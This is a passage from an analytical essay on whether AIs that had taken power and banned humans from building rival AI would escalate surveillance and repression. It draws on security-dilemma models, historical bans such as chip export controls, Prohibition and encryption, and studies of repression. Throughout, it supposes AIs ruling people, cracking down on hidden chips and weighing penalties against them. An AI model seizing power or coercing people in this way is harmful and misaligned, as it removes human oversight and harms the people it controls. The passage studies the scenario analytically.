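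It therefore makes sense for a normal party to be peaceful only if the probability that the other is hostile by nature is at most 1 / (1 + *l*/(1 − *g*)). With *g* = 0.5 and *l* = 1, the limit is one third. The AIs in the earlier example would then stay peaceful if they interpreted a hidden cache correctly, which puts the probability of hostility at 12 per cent, but would crack down if they misread it, which puts the probability at 69 per cent.

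Peace requires each side's suspicion of the other to stay below the level at which it would act first. If everyone knows that people are peaceful, but people think the AIs are probably hostile, people will still act first to protect themselves. The AIs can foresee this and will act against them, even though they never doubted that people were peaceful.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky then have the parties meet repeatedly and take turns moving first. If each side starts with a suspicion of 10 per cent and has a 5 per cent chance of mistaking a peaceful act for a hostile one, the first mover now risks being misunderstood as well as exploited. With the payoffs above, it will act peacefully only if its suspicion is below 47 per cent.

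In the first round people act peacefully, but the AIs misread the act. Their suspicion jumps to 69 per cent, and they open the next round with a hostile act. People cannot tell whether the AIs are hostile by nature or are reacting to a mistake, so their own suspicion rises to 53 per cent and they respond with hostility too. Neither side ever again sees a reason to try peace, so one misreading leaves two normal parties in permanent conflict.

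The two sides get stuck in conflict because people do not know that the AIs have misread them. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that two normal parties always reach peace eventually if each can see what the other perceived. People would then recognise the AIs' hostility as fear and keep acting peacefully until the AIs perceived them correctly. If the AIs published what their detectors had flagged, and why, the situation would be closer to this version of the model.

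In a third version, the parties have short memories, as when a new generation knows that its people are in a conflict but not how it began. The longer the two sides have had for an accident to start a conflict, the less anyone can infer about either side's character from the fact that they are in one. Eventually someone tries peace again, and the conflict comes in cycles. With the numbers above, a normal party tries peace every third round.

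Fewer misreadings would not make these cycles much more peaceful. If the chance of a misreading falls from 5 to 1 per cent, a hostile act becomes much stronger evidence of a hostile character, and the parties make a fresh start only every twelfth round. About 5 per cent of rounds open with a hostile act at either misreading rate.

Kydd found earlier that conflicts between parties who both want only security should be a small share of all conflicts, especially as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that this holds when the parties meet once but can fail when they meet repeatedly. Some historical evidence supports Kydd, though. In *Introduction*, an appreciation of Jervis's work, Gavin recalls being stunned to realise that Jervis did not think the security dilemma had caused the Cold War. Jervis also noted that scholars still disagree about the First World War.

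Incumbent AIs would probably keep complete records, so they would be more at risk of the permanent trap than of cycles. But Acemoglu and Wolitzky assume that each party cares only about the current round. AIs that expected to hold power for centuries would have much to gain from an occasional peaceful experiment, and could withstand its failure.

Poor detection can cause trouble even when each side knows exactly what the other wants. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model of deterrence, one party is tempted to cheat, and an inspector decides whether to punish it after an alarm. If the party never cheated, the inspector would dismiss every alarm as false, and the party would then start to cheat. In equilibrium, the party cheats some of the time and the inspector punishes it after some alarms.

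To see the effect of false alarms, suppose unpunished cheating is worth 2 to people, peaceful compliance is worth 1, and an innocent person loses 1 if punished. The inspector has the same payoffs as in the earlier example. If 5 per cent of honest behaviour sets off an alarm, people cheat about 2 per cent of the time and the inspector punishes 53 per cent of alarms. If the false alarm rate is 20 per cent, people cheat 9 per cent of the time and the inspector punishes 63 per cent of alarms. Worse detectors therefore lead to both more cheating and more punishment. AIs that could commit in advance to punishing alarms at slightly above these rates would stop the cheating altogether, but they would have to keep punishing innocent people indefinitely.

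### Why AIs and humans might misjudge each other

Goldstein expects ignorance to make humans and AIs disagree about who would win a war. The same ignorance would affect how each side judged the other's precautions. It is hard to tell whether a hundred hidden chips are a defence or a threat without knowing what somebody could do with them.

Tests of AI systems give little help in predicting who would win a war, since nobody can convert an exam score into a chance of victory. A war with AIs might be fought largely over information and control of the internet rather than territory, and biological weapons might have no effect on an AI. AI systems also make decisions much faster than people and can behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations, and their designers have limited insight into how they reach their goals.

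Goldstein recognises that this shows only that the outcome would be hard to predict. Two equally unsure sides could still agree on the odds, so he adds reasons why they might not. AIs and humans may analyse the same evidence differently. Many humans may regard AIs as permanently docile and put their own chance of victory at 100 per cent. Both sides also have reasons to bluff, and bluffs work better when nobody has reliable figures to check them against.

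His argument about overconfident humans fits the time before AIs take power better than the time after. People living under AI rule would hardly consider the AIs docile. They might make the opposite mistake and suspect that the AIs had planned every power cut, which would make them more likely to hide chips. The AIs would have records of almost everything people did, so humans would be the less informed side.

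### When one side is far weaker

According to CESRAN's *The Perceptions of Robert Jervis*, Robert Jervis's models concern how leaders judge other states that have the military capability to harm them. People under incumbent AIs might have no such capability except through a rival AI they had not yet built.

Jervis considered how vulnerability affects the security dilemma. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was an island with a stable government and could wait to see whether a disturbance in Europe became dangerous. Austria had strong neighbours and a population that foreign revolutions might inspire, so it might have been too late to act once an enemy had revealed itself. Austria's foreign minister, Metternich, therefore claimed that great powers had a duty to supervise the governments of smaller states and keep them from taking "false and pernicious steps". British leaders rejected this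 doctrine.

If a rival AI needed years and a huge data centre to become dangerous, incumbent AIs would be in a position like Britain's. But if a rival could overtake them within days of somebody switching it on, they would be more like Austria, and might claim, as Metternich did, a right to supervise everyone, even people who were weak in other respects.

In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's formula, the AIs' choice depends heavily on how much they would lose by trusting a hostile group (*l*). If *g* stays at 0.5 and they would lose almost nothing (*l* = 0.01), they can stay peaceful even when they are 98 per cent sure that the group is hostile. At *l* = 10, the highest level of suspicion at which they can stay peaceful is below 5 per cent. The 10 per cent suspicion in the earlier example would then be enough for a crackdown before anyone had hidden a chip.

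The formula applies to people too. If hidden chips would be useless against hostile AIs, hiding them doesn't make people safer, so they have little reason to take the risk. A spiral between such unequal sides therefore requires that the chips could make a real difference, or that people wrongly believe they could. If people believed this but the AIs didn't, people might keep hiding chips while the AIs ignored them.

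The AIs' great strength could make them calmer but people more afraid. Jervis observed that when a state is safe because it is more powerful than its neighbours, they have little leverage over it if it misbehaves. People would have to rely on the AIs' good intentions, with hardly any way to check them.

Very perceptive AIs would know how many peaceful people hid hardware and would notice when a new rule had frightened them. This would prevent most of the misreadings in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, at least on the AIs' side. The AIs might also learn that some people really were hostile, and the deterrence model would then be a better guide to dealing with those people.

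Even if the AIs knew exactly what people want today, they could not know what those people or their children will want later. Jervis made the same point about states, which cannot ignore the possibility that a peaceful neighbour will become aggressive. He called a security dilemma "deep" when both sides would settle for safety but circumstances prevent them from being safe at the same time. Denying people computing power could create such a dilemma if people felt safe only with the means to build a rival AI and the AIs felt safe only when nobody had those means.

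## Have earlier bans on capabilities led to deeper monitoring?

Fear can give an enforcer reasons to tighten a ban, but governments that banned other capabilities did not always tighten those bans or keep them tight. The best-known account of how state power grows and lasts is *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), in which the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that the US federal government expanded mainly through the two world wars and the Great Depression. According to a summary by Econlib, an economics website, the government taxed, spent and regulated more during each crisis, then gave up much of the added power afterwards, but never all of it. Higgs called this a ratchet effect. Econlib's more recent example is the surveillance that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001.

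The economist Tyler Cowen doubted that crises explain so much of the growth of government. In a passage that Econlib (2014) reprints, he pointed out that Sweden stayed out of both world wars and had a fairly mild depression in the 1930s, yet has one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy. Most of the growth that Higgs attributed to crises would probably have happened anyway.

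Higgs wrote about wars and depressions, but we can turn his idea into a test for bans by asking three questions. Did people evade the ban before control tightened? Did control tighten because they evaded it? Did it stay tight afterwards, even when evasion fell? Cowen's objection applies to the second question, since a government may have other reasons to tighten a ban that people are evading.

### American controls on AI chips for China

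The closest precedent for a ban on computing power is the American attempt to keep advanced AI chips from China. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, began requiring licences for chips above certain performance limits. Nvidia then designed chips for China that fell just below the limits, which was legal. A year later BIS rewrote the limits to cover those chips and extended the licence requirement to more countries.

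*More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, reported that BIS described this as closing loopholes. It also mentioned press reports that updates would come at least once a year. Chips improve so fast that BIS would have had to keep revising its limits even if nobody had tried to get round them.

Smuggling grew alongside the legal workarounds. Prosecutors say one scheme began around October 2023, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). They charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of technology. One of the three pleaded guilty in October 2026. That same month, police arrested the owner of a California technology company over another set of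 servers, as the Department of Justice announced in *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026).

Nobody knows how many chips got through. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, used patchy reports from sellers to estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand did in 2024, with a median of about 140,000 (CNAS 2025). *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. The 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

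The range is wide because most of the smuggling may be undetected. Indictments and news reports allege diversions equivalent to nearly 300,000 H100s. Epoch AI adjusted this figure for false allegations and undetected cases. Drawing on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, it assumed that investigators detect about a quarter of the smuggling, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent. A separate estimate, based on the number of dealers in China and how much each sells, gave a similar total. Customs records also suggest large hidden flows. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of these exports.

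Tighter rules caused some of this smuggling. In April 2025 the government began requiring licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia had made to comply with earlier limits. The Financial Times found that smugglers brought in more than $1 billion of AI chips between April and July. When the government lifted the restriction in July, demand on the grey market appeared to fall, at least at first. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power smuggled each year tripled between 2024 and 2025. The number of chips rose by only about two thirds, but smugglers had switched to more powerful models.

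Evasion is only one influence on how strict controls are, and the US government loosened several of them from May 2025. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. It also covered the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of the most advanced closed models. In May, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In November it suspended for a year another rule, which had extended the restrictions on blacklisted firms to companies they owned. In January 2026, BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced that officials would consider applications to sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, case by case instead of presuming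 that they should be denied.

Loosening the ban brought more monitoring. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States, and buyers had to screen their own customers to keep forbidden parties from using the chips remotely. Inspectors enforcing a conditional permission have to know who is using the chips and for what, while a complete ban only requires them to find chips where there should be none.

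Remote use had become a large gap in the controls. A Chinese company that could not import chips could rent them in a Malaysian data centre, generally without breaking American law. Guidance of 31 May 2026 restated that exporters needed a licence to sell chips to a Chinese-headquartered company, even if the buyer was outside China (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026). It did not stop such a company from renting someone else's chips.

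A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 does restrict renting. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that the sender knows will supply a significant volume of computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is roughly 760 H100s, far more than the sixteen that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unsupervised. Linked data centres count as one, and an owner whose customers change may need a licence for chips it already has.

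The rule also places much heavier demands on people who are not suspected of anything. Data centres, chip factories and exporters must investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers. Exports of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence because of the risk of diversion, though American companies are exempt. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or lose access to chips. BIS (2026) said the purpose was to stop anyone from circumventing the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

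Politics affected the rule's timing. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that it came days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in a scandal involving Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under scrutiny for possibly diverting chips to China. Megaspeed says it complies with all export laws. A former Commerce official said the affair had weakened the argument Huang had championed for selling chips to China. That week Nvidia stopped selling AI chips to China, even though it had permission, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

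Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes another route. A CBS investigation found that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia.

Congress is considering more direct monitoring, in which chips report their location. One method is for a server in a known place to send a chip a signal and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Reuters reported that Representative Bill Foster, a former chip designer, originally also wanted regulators to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. The Chip Security Act, which he and seven other lawmakers introduced in May 2025, required only a way to verify location. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a commentary from the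 Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that the draft put off more invasive measures, such as slowing chips down remotely, until after a feasibility study.

The version a House committee passed in March 2026 is weaker still in one respect, because the Commerce Department could choose on-site audits instead of signals from the chip. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the audits need only be "periodic", so companies could move incriminating items elsewhere before the auditors arrived. The chip industry's trade association has called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but Foster says Nvidia representatives privately told him the company could do it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says*, 2026). In mid-November 2026 negotiators were still deciding whether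 to include the bill in the annual defence act. Even a perfect location signal would not reveal who was using a chip remotely, so it would not close the gap that the November rule addresses.

The chip controls pass the first part of the test and much of the second, since officials named circumvention as their reason in both 2023 and 2026. They do not clearly pass the third. Morrison Foerster describes the trend since 2022 as a gradual expansion "in fits and starts", and the government was willing to relax controls for the sake of trade while smuggling was widespread. Incumbent AIs would not have a company like Nvidia pressing them to sell chips. Unlike Chinese buyers, people living under those AIs would also not have a government of their own under which selling smuggled chips is legal.

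### Alcohol prohibition

From January 1920, the Eighteenth Amendment banned Americans from making, selling or transporting alcoholic drinks, but not from drinking them. People smuggled whisky from Canada, distilled their own and got prescriptions for it from willing doctors. The economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated in 1991 that alcohol consumption first fell to about 30 per cent of its pre-Prohibition level, then rose to 60 or 70 per cent within several years.

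The government responded with wider searches. In 1925 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of two bootleggers after agents stopped their car without a warrant and found 68 bottles behind the upholstery. The Court reasoned that a car could drive away while the police were applying for a warrant, so officers needed only good reason to believe it held contraband. Bootleggers were also stealing industrial alcohol and redistilling it, so in 1927 the government made manufacturers add more poison to it, and people died from drinking it.

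Wiretapping followed the same pattern. Roy Olmstead, a former police lieutenant in Seattle, ran a smuggling business, largely by telephone, that took in about $2 million a year. Federal agents tapped the lines for months without a warrant, attaching their wires in the street and in the basement of his office building. In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that this was not a search, because the agents had never entered his property. In dissent, Justice Louis Brandeis warned that the government would one day find ways to read people's papers without taking them out of the drawer.

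In March 1929 Congress raised the maximum prison term for a first offence of making or selling alcohol from six months to five years, and the maximum fine from $1,000 to $10,000. Up to this point, control seems only to have tightened under Prohibition, as the government responded to evasion by searching more widely and punishing more harshly.

Less than five years later, the ban was gone. Enforcement had always depended on local cooperation, and New York had repealed its own enforcement law in 1923. Liquor cases crowded the federal courts, and juries often refused to convict. Then the Depression made the lost taxes harder to bear, because alcohol had supplied roughly a third of federal revenue before the income tax. Voters elected a Congress and president who favoured repeal, and the states ratified it in December 1933.

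The surveillance powers lasted longer. Congress restricted wiretapping in 1934, and three years later the Supreme Court kept wiretap evidence out of federal trials, but the Court did not overrule *Olmstead* until 1967. The police can still search a car without a warrant under the 1925 decision. These powers are the best evidence for Higgs's ratchet in this case, since they outlasted the ban they had helped enforce, even though repeal had made most of the evasion pointless.

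Banning alcohol is more like banning small-scale AI research than banning large computing clusters. Anyone with sugar and yeast can make alcohol at home, and people could do small-scale research on hardware they already own. But far more people want to drink alcohol than want to train a language model, so a research ban would probably provoke much less evasion.

### Laws against teaching Black Americans to read

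People whom slave states banned from reading could not vote to overturn the law. In 1740, the year after an uprising at the Stono River, South Carolina set a £100 fine for teaching enslaved people to write. It did not forbid teaching them to read, which many slaveholders thought useful for religious instruction. In 1800, a few months after Virginia authorities discovered a planned revolt, South Carolina banned Black people from meeting for "mental instruction" behind closed doors. Virginia outlawed schools for enslaved people in 1819.

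The broadest laws came in two groups, before and after August 1831, when Nat Turner, who could read, led a rebellion in which enslaved people killed about 55 white Virginians. The earlier laws can't have been a response to the rebellion, though popular accounts often treat it as the cause. In December 1829, Georgia banned teaching any Black person, enslaved or free, to read or write. Louisiana and North Carolina banned teaching enslaved people in 1830, and Virginia extended its ban to schools for free Black people in April 1831.

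In September 1829 David Walker, a free Black man in Boston, published an *Appeal* that urged enslaved people to resist. Sailors carried copies to southern ports, and the pamphlet alarmed legislators there. North Carolina's law stated that teaching enslaved people to read tended "to produce insurrection and rebellion".

More laws followed Turner's 1831 rebellion. In 1832 Alabama set fines of $250 to $500 for teaching any Black person to spell, read or write. Two years later South Carolina extended its ban to reading, with up to fifty lashes for a free Black person who taught. Virginia decided in 1838 that free Black people who left the state to get an education could not return. Missouri passed its ban in 1847.

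Secret schools became common once open ones were illegal. Susie King Taylor, who was born into slavery in Georgia in 1848, later described going to one in Savannah. She and her brother wrapped their books in paper to hide them from the police. The 25 or 30 pupils arrived one at a time, and neighbours assumed they were learning a trade. Savannah's best-known secret teacher, Jane Deveaux, taught for decades without being caught.

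The authorities did catch others. In 1854 a court in Norfolk, Virginia, jailed Margaret Douglass, a white woman, for a month for teaching free Black children. Estimates of the share of enslaved people who could read by 1860 range from about 5 to 10 per cent.

These laws fit the idea of a ratchet better than Prohibition does, because they grew stricter for a century and ended only when the Union defeated the slave states in war. But legislators tightened them mostly in response to revolts, planned revolts and a pamphlet, rather than evasion, and they banned schools that had often been legal until then. The laws therefore pass the first part of the test only if resistance of any kind counts, not just secret teaching. The slave states of Kentucky and Tennessee never banned teaching enslaved people to read, although their legislators also knew about Turner's revolt.

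People can teach each other AI research, just as they can teach each other to read, and nobody can confiscate what they have learned. But someone who learned to read could use the skill at once with a single newspaper, whereas someone who learned how to build a rival AI would still need the computing power. Incumbents with firm control of the hardware might therefore have less reason than slaveholders did to police what people know.

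### Strong encryption

In the 1990s the American government tried and failed to restrict another kind of knowledge, strong encryption. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, and each extra bit in the key doubles the number of possible keys. The government classed strong encryption as a munition and generally let companies export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, which allows about a trillion possible keys. In 1997 a graduate student broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 ordinary computers.

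In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and within days people had copied it abroad over the internet despite US export rules on encryption. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years without bringing charges. His supporters also published the program's source code as a book, because the rules did not cover printed text, and people in Europe scanned it back into a computer.

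In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls strongly but let the government listen. Two agencies would each hold half of every chip's key. Every encrypted call would carry data identifying the chip, and police with legal authority for a wiretap could obtain both halves of its key. The proposal was partly a response to PGP, but officials also feared that ordinary criminals would buy an encrypted telephone that AT&T was about to sell legally.

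Private companies did not have to use Clipper, and hardly any chose to. Foreign customers had no reason to buy a telephone that the American government could tap. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to use the chip's encryption while disabling the government's access. The chip checked the identifying data with a code only 16 bits long, so a computer could try about 65,000 forgeries in less than an hour and find one that the chip accepted.

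Some officials wanted to respond by making access compulsory. In 1997 a House committee approved a bill that would have banned the sale of encryption inside the United States unless the government could read the encrypted data. A second committee rejected a similar proposal, and neither became law. Software companies complained that foreign competitors were taking their customers. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the export rules violated free speech, although it later agreed to rehear the case. In January 2000 the government allowed companies to export retail encryption with keys of any length, after a one-time review.

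So the first part of the test is met, but the attempt to tighten control in response to evasion collapsed. Surveillance continued in other ways. A 1994 law required telephone companies to build their networks so that the police could tap them. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 showed that the National Security Agency was spending about $250 million a year on a programme that included secretly weakening commercial encryption. The government had lost the public argument but found a method that did not require anyone's consent. Incumbent AIs that met open opposition to inspections might do the same.

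### Why some controls collapsed

The restricted groups had very different means of fighting back.

| Ban | Votes and courts | Who profited from evasion or repeal | Outside help | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips for China | None of their own in the US | Nvidia, cloud companies, smugglers | The Chinese state and its chip industry | Expanded overall, with large reversals |
| Alcohol | Both, though the main surveillance cases went against them | Bootleggers, brewers, the Treasury | Foreign distillers, states that stopped enforcing | Repealed, but some police powers remained |
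| Teaching Black people to read | Enslaved people had neither; free Black people had few legal rights | Few people with influence | Northern abolitionists, then the Union army | Tightened until the slave states lost a war |
| Encryption | Both | The software industry | Foreign programmers and competitors | Mostly lifted |

In each case where a government gave way, somebody it had to listen to was losing money or freedom because of the ban. Such influence does not depend only on votes. Chinese AI companies cannot vote in American elections, but the US government relaxed controls on them several times because American companies wanted to sell to them and could lobby for it. Enslaved people rarely had anyone with that kind of influence on their side. Some slaveholders taught them illegally, but legislators feared revolt far more than they feared inconveniencing those few slaveholders.

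The cost of enforcement supports the same conclusion. Prohibition required new agents, courts and prisons, and it eliminated a large source of tax revenue. Export controls on encryption cost American companies sales but didn't stop foreigners from getting good encryption. Slave states, in contrast, already had patrols that stopped and searched Black people for other reasons, so having them look for books as well added little expense.

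People under incumbent AIs might keep their elections and courts, but these would not bind the AIs without their consent. Smugglers could still make money, but no large company could make the AIs care about lost sales. Outside help would have to come from other AIs, if the incumbents were divided. In these respects, people's position would be closest to that of enslaved people, which has the worst historical record of the four. But slaveholders depended on the labour of the people they kept from reading and controlled every part of their lives, whereas incumbent AIs might need nothing from people and forbid them only a few activities. People who were otherwise free would have less reason to revolt, and the AIs would have less to fear from them.

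These four bans are also a biased sample. They are well known partly because people evaded them or fought over them, so they were almost certain to pass the first part of the test and cannot be used to estimate how often bans provoke evasion. Suppose people quietly obey 80 out of 100 bans and widely evade the other 20, and governments permanently tighten control in 10 of those 20. Someone who studied only the evaded bans would conclude that half of all bans lead to a ratchet, when the true figure is one in ten.

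The opposite error is also possible. If control tightened so fast that evasion never started, there would be no secret schools or court cases for historians to find, and they might conclude that people accepted the ban. All four bans are also American, and three operated under contested elections, an independent judiciary and a free press. Statistical studies of repression cover many more countries, including dictatorships, so they give a better idea of how often coercion provokes more resistance.

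## Does harsher coercion bring more resistance or less?

When people resist a government, it nearly always represses them more. Davenport's *State Repression and Political Order* calls this pattern the "law of coercive responsiveness", and counts harassment, spying, bans, arrests, torture and mass killing as repression. Forty years of research have found no such consistent effect of repression on dissent. Davenport and Loyle's *The States Must Be Crazy* lists studies in which repression increased dissent and others in which it reduced it. Davenport and Loyle found it puzzling that governments keep repressing people when they can't be sure it will work.

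Control would spiral only if coercion increased resistance and resistance led to more coercion. If coercion reduced resistance, incumbent AIs would have less to respond to, though they might keep all the control they had gained.

Failed repression need not lead to more repression. Moore (2000), in *The Repression of Dissent*, argued that governments tend to switch tactics when protest continues, moving from concessions to repression or from repression to concessions.

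Governments also repress people who have not yet done anything. *Licensing Repression* (Davenport, 2015) distinguishes governments that react to dissent from those that name a threat in advance, as the United States did with communists from the 1930s through the 1960s. Naming a threat lets officials use coercion without the usual consequences, such as losing office. Capability denial would start this way, since the AIs would ban rival AI before anyone had built one. Research on how governments react to dissent is therefore more relevant to whether a ban would tighten than to why it would begin.

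### People switch methods

Studies of repression disagree partly because they count different kinds of dissent. The political scientist Mark Lichbach argued that dissidents choose between violent and nonviolent methods, and move towards whichever the government punishes less. A crackdown on marches might then lead to fewer marches and more bombings. Researchers would conclude that repression works or that it backfires, depending on whether they counted marches or bombings.

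Moore (1998), in *Repression and Dissent*, tested Lichbach's theory against two others: that the effect of repression depends on the type of regime, and that repression quiets people in the short run but provokes them in the long run. Only Lichbach's theory fitted the data. *Organization, Repression and the Violent Escalation and De-Escalation of Nonviolent Protest*, a master's thesis by Larsen (2020), examined protests in Africa and Asia from 2010 to 2018. It found that peaceful protests tended to turn violent after governments repressed them, while violent protesters tended to switch to peaceful methods.

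People living under an AI-imposed ban could resist it openly or evade it. If the AIs arrested everyone who marched against the ban, some marchers would go home, but others might start hiding chips. That would be worse for the AIs, because hidden chips, unlike marches, could help someone build a rival AI. AIs that understood this might tolerate marches and petitions and punish only secret projects. But few marchers would know how to train a large model, so the AIs might decide that they could suppress both the protests and the secret projects.

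### The dissent that never happens

People also decide whether to resist based on what they expect the government to do. Ritter and Conrad point out in *Preventing and Responding to Dissent* that this makes the effect of repression very hard to measure. Where people expect harsh treatment, most stay home, and researchers cannot count the protests this prevents.

Suppose 100 otherwise similar towns each have one group with a grievance. In 50 towns the police are lenient, and 40 groups protest. The police disperse them, and 20 protest again. In the other 50 towns the police are brutal, so only the five angriest groups protest. The police beat them, and four of the five protest again.

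Towns that beat protesters had nine protests in all, compared with 60 in towns that treated them more mildly. A researcher who looked only at groups that had already protested would miss this difference. They would find that 80 per cent returned after a beating, against 50 per cent after milder treatment, and might conclude that brutality provokes resistance.

Expectations also distort the evidence for the law of coercive responsiveness. Ritter and Conrad used rainfall to isolate dissent's effect on repression, since rain keeps people off the streets for reasons unrelated to politics. They found that dissent had no significant effect on later repression in African provinces and American states whose governments repressed people preventively.

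Incumbent AIs would probably be an extreme case. If people believed that the AIs caught nearly every hidden project, hardly anyone would start one, and those who did would be unusually determined or badly informed. An AI that judged humanity by the people it caught would overestimate how hostile people are in general.

### Shelling, bombing and punishment

Sun, Tyson and Ritter (2024) count action as backlash only if it occurred because activists and bystanders saw the repression. If a movement doubles in size after a crackdown but would have doubled anyway, its growth is not backlash.

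Most historical examples can't meet this standard. *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (Lyall 2009) describes the Russian village of Liakhovo, which German troops razed during the Second World War after partisans destroyed a convoy. The number of partisan bands in the surrounding region then rose from 39 to 74. But without a similar place that the Germans had spared, nobody can tell how much of that rise the razing caused. Interviews with fighters who joined after losing their homes don't settle this either, because they leave out everyone who lost a home and did not join.

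Lyall found something closer to an experiment in Chechnya, where Russia was fighting insurgents. From 2000 to 2005, two Russian bases shelled villages almost at random. One followed a doctrine of firing at irregular times, without any sign of the enemy, to make it dangerous for insurgents to move. The other seems to have fired mostly because its soldiers were drunk or careless. Lyall identified 159 strikes, which killed at least 265 people. He paired each shelled village with an unshelled one with similar population, poverty, terrain and recent history of fighting.

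The shelled villages averaged 2.11 insurgent attacks in the 90 days before a strike and 1.50 in the 90 days after it. The average in the paired villages fell only from 2.15 to 2.05 over the same periods. The shelling therefore prevented about half an attack per strike, a reduction of 24 per cent. Insurgents did not seem to have moved to neighbouring villages, because attacks there also fell slightly.

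This result was surprising because an earlier review, which Lyall cites, listed at least a hundred studies in which violence against whole communities had provoked more insurgent violence. His explanation is that attacks on a community can turn villagers against the insurgents, who have brought danger on them and cannot protect them.

American bombing in Vietnam had the opposite effect. In *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, Dell and Querubin estimated this effect using the way the United States chose its targets. An algorithm combined data about each population centre into a security score. Rounding then gave some nearly identical places different grades, and the Air Force was more likely to bomb those with the worse grade. Since the places were otherwise similar, later differences between them were probably due to the bombing.

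Bombing increased the insurgents' military and political activity, weakened local government and reduced participation in noncommunist civic groups. Dell and Querubin also compared places on either side of a boundary between two military regions with different strategies. The strategy that relied on overwhelming firepower probably led to more insurgent attacks and made people think worse of the United States. Dell and Querubin caution that the comparison does not show whether the gentler strategy was better than staying out of the war.

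Both studies are well designed, so their results may differ because the wars did. By 2005 only 500 to 750 active insurgents remained in Chechnya, down from 10,000 or more at the start of the war. The Vietnamese insurgents had North Vietnam's support. Lyall also followed each village for only 90 days after a strike, and someone who has lost a brother may wait longer than that to take revenge.

Neither design can detect anger that spreads evenly. If the shelling of one village had enraged all of Chechnya, attacks would have risen in shelled and unshelled villages alike, and comparing them would not have shown the increase. This matters a great deal for a worldwide ban, because a raid on one university would be news everywhere and might have a larger effect on the rest of the world than on the university.

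The amount of repression may also explain why results vary. The political scientist Yuri Zhukov examined 35,130 incidents of government violence and 9,451 of rebel violence in Chechnya between 2000 and 2012, and checked his findings against data from 71 other countries. According to Inkstick's *A Desert Called Peace Part II*, he found that a government does worst when it uses enough repression to make enemies but not enough to stop them from fighting.

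If the same were true of an AI ban, incumbents would have reason either to leave people mostly alone or to use so much force from the start that nobody could respond. But unlike the shelling that Lyall studied, most government violence is far from random. Governments use more of it where they expect trouble, so some of the rebel attacks that follow moderate repression might have happened anyway.

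### Rewarding people who comply

Dugan and Chenoweth (2012), in *Moving Beyond Deterrence*, argued that governments should make it more rewarding to abstain from violence, as well as punishing it. START, a terrorism research centre, reports that in their study of Israeli policy towards Palestinians between 1987 and 2004, rewards reduced terrorism more than punishments did. Repression was associated with more attacks and conciliation with fewer. According to *Laura Dugan* (Crime and Justice Research Alliance), this was especially true of actions that affected the general Palestinian population. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from a near-random shelling or a rounding rule, because a government may become more conciliatory when it already expects fewer attacks.

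A small calculation shows why it matters so much whom a government punishes. Suppose a hidden project is worth 10 to the person running it unless the AIs find it, which they do 20 per cent of the time. If the penalty is 20, the project is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, while obeying is worth 0, so the person will go ahead. A penalty above 40 would make obeying the better choice.

If the AIs also wrongly punish 10 per cent of the people who obey, obeying is risky too, and the penalty has to exceed 80 before it deters anyone. If the AIs punished innocent and guilty people at the same rate, no penalty would be large enough, because obeying would offer no protection.

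Rewards also depend on good information. With the original penalty of 20 and no wrongful punishment, a payment of just over 4 would be enough to make people obey if only those who obeyed received it. But people with undiscovered projects would collect it too. The payment would then have to exceed 20, because only the 20 per cent of people with forbidden projects whom the AIs caught would lose it.

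### Surveillance in China

Better information should therefore make both punishment and rewards more effective, but in practice it may lead a government to punish more and reward less. Xu (2020) points out in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* that dictators do not know who their most committed opponents are, because people hide their views. A dictator who cannot identify them has to keep everyone else content, for example by paying for welfare, so that few people will join them. Once surveillance identifies them, it is cheaper to arrest them.

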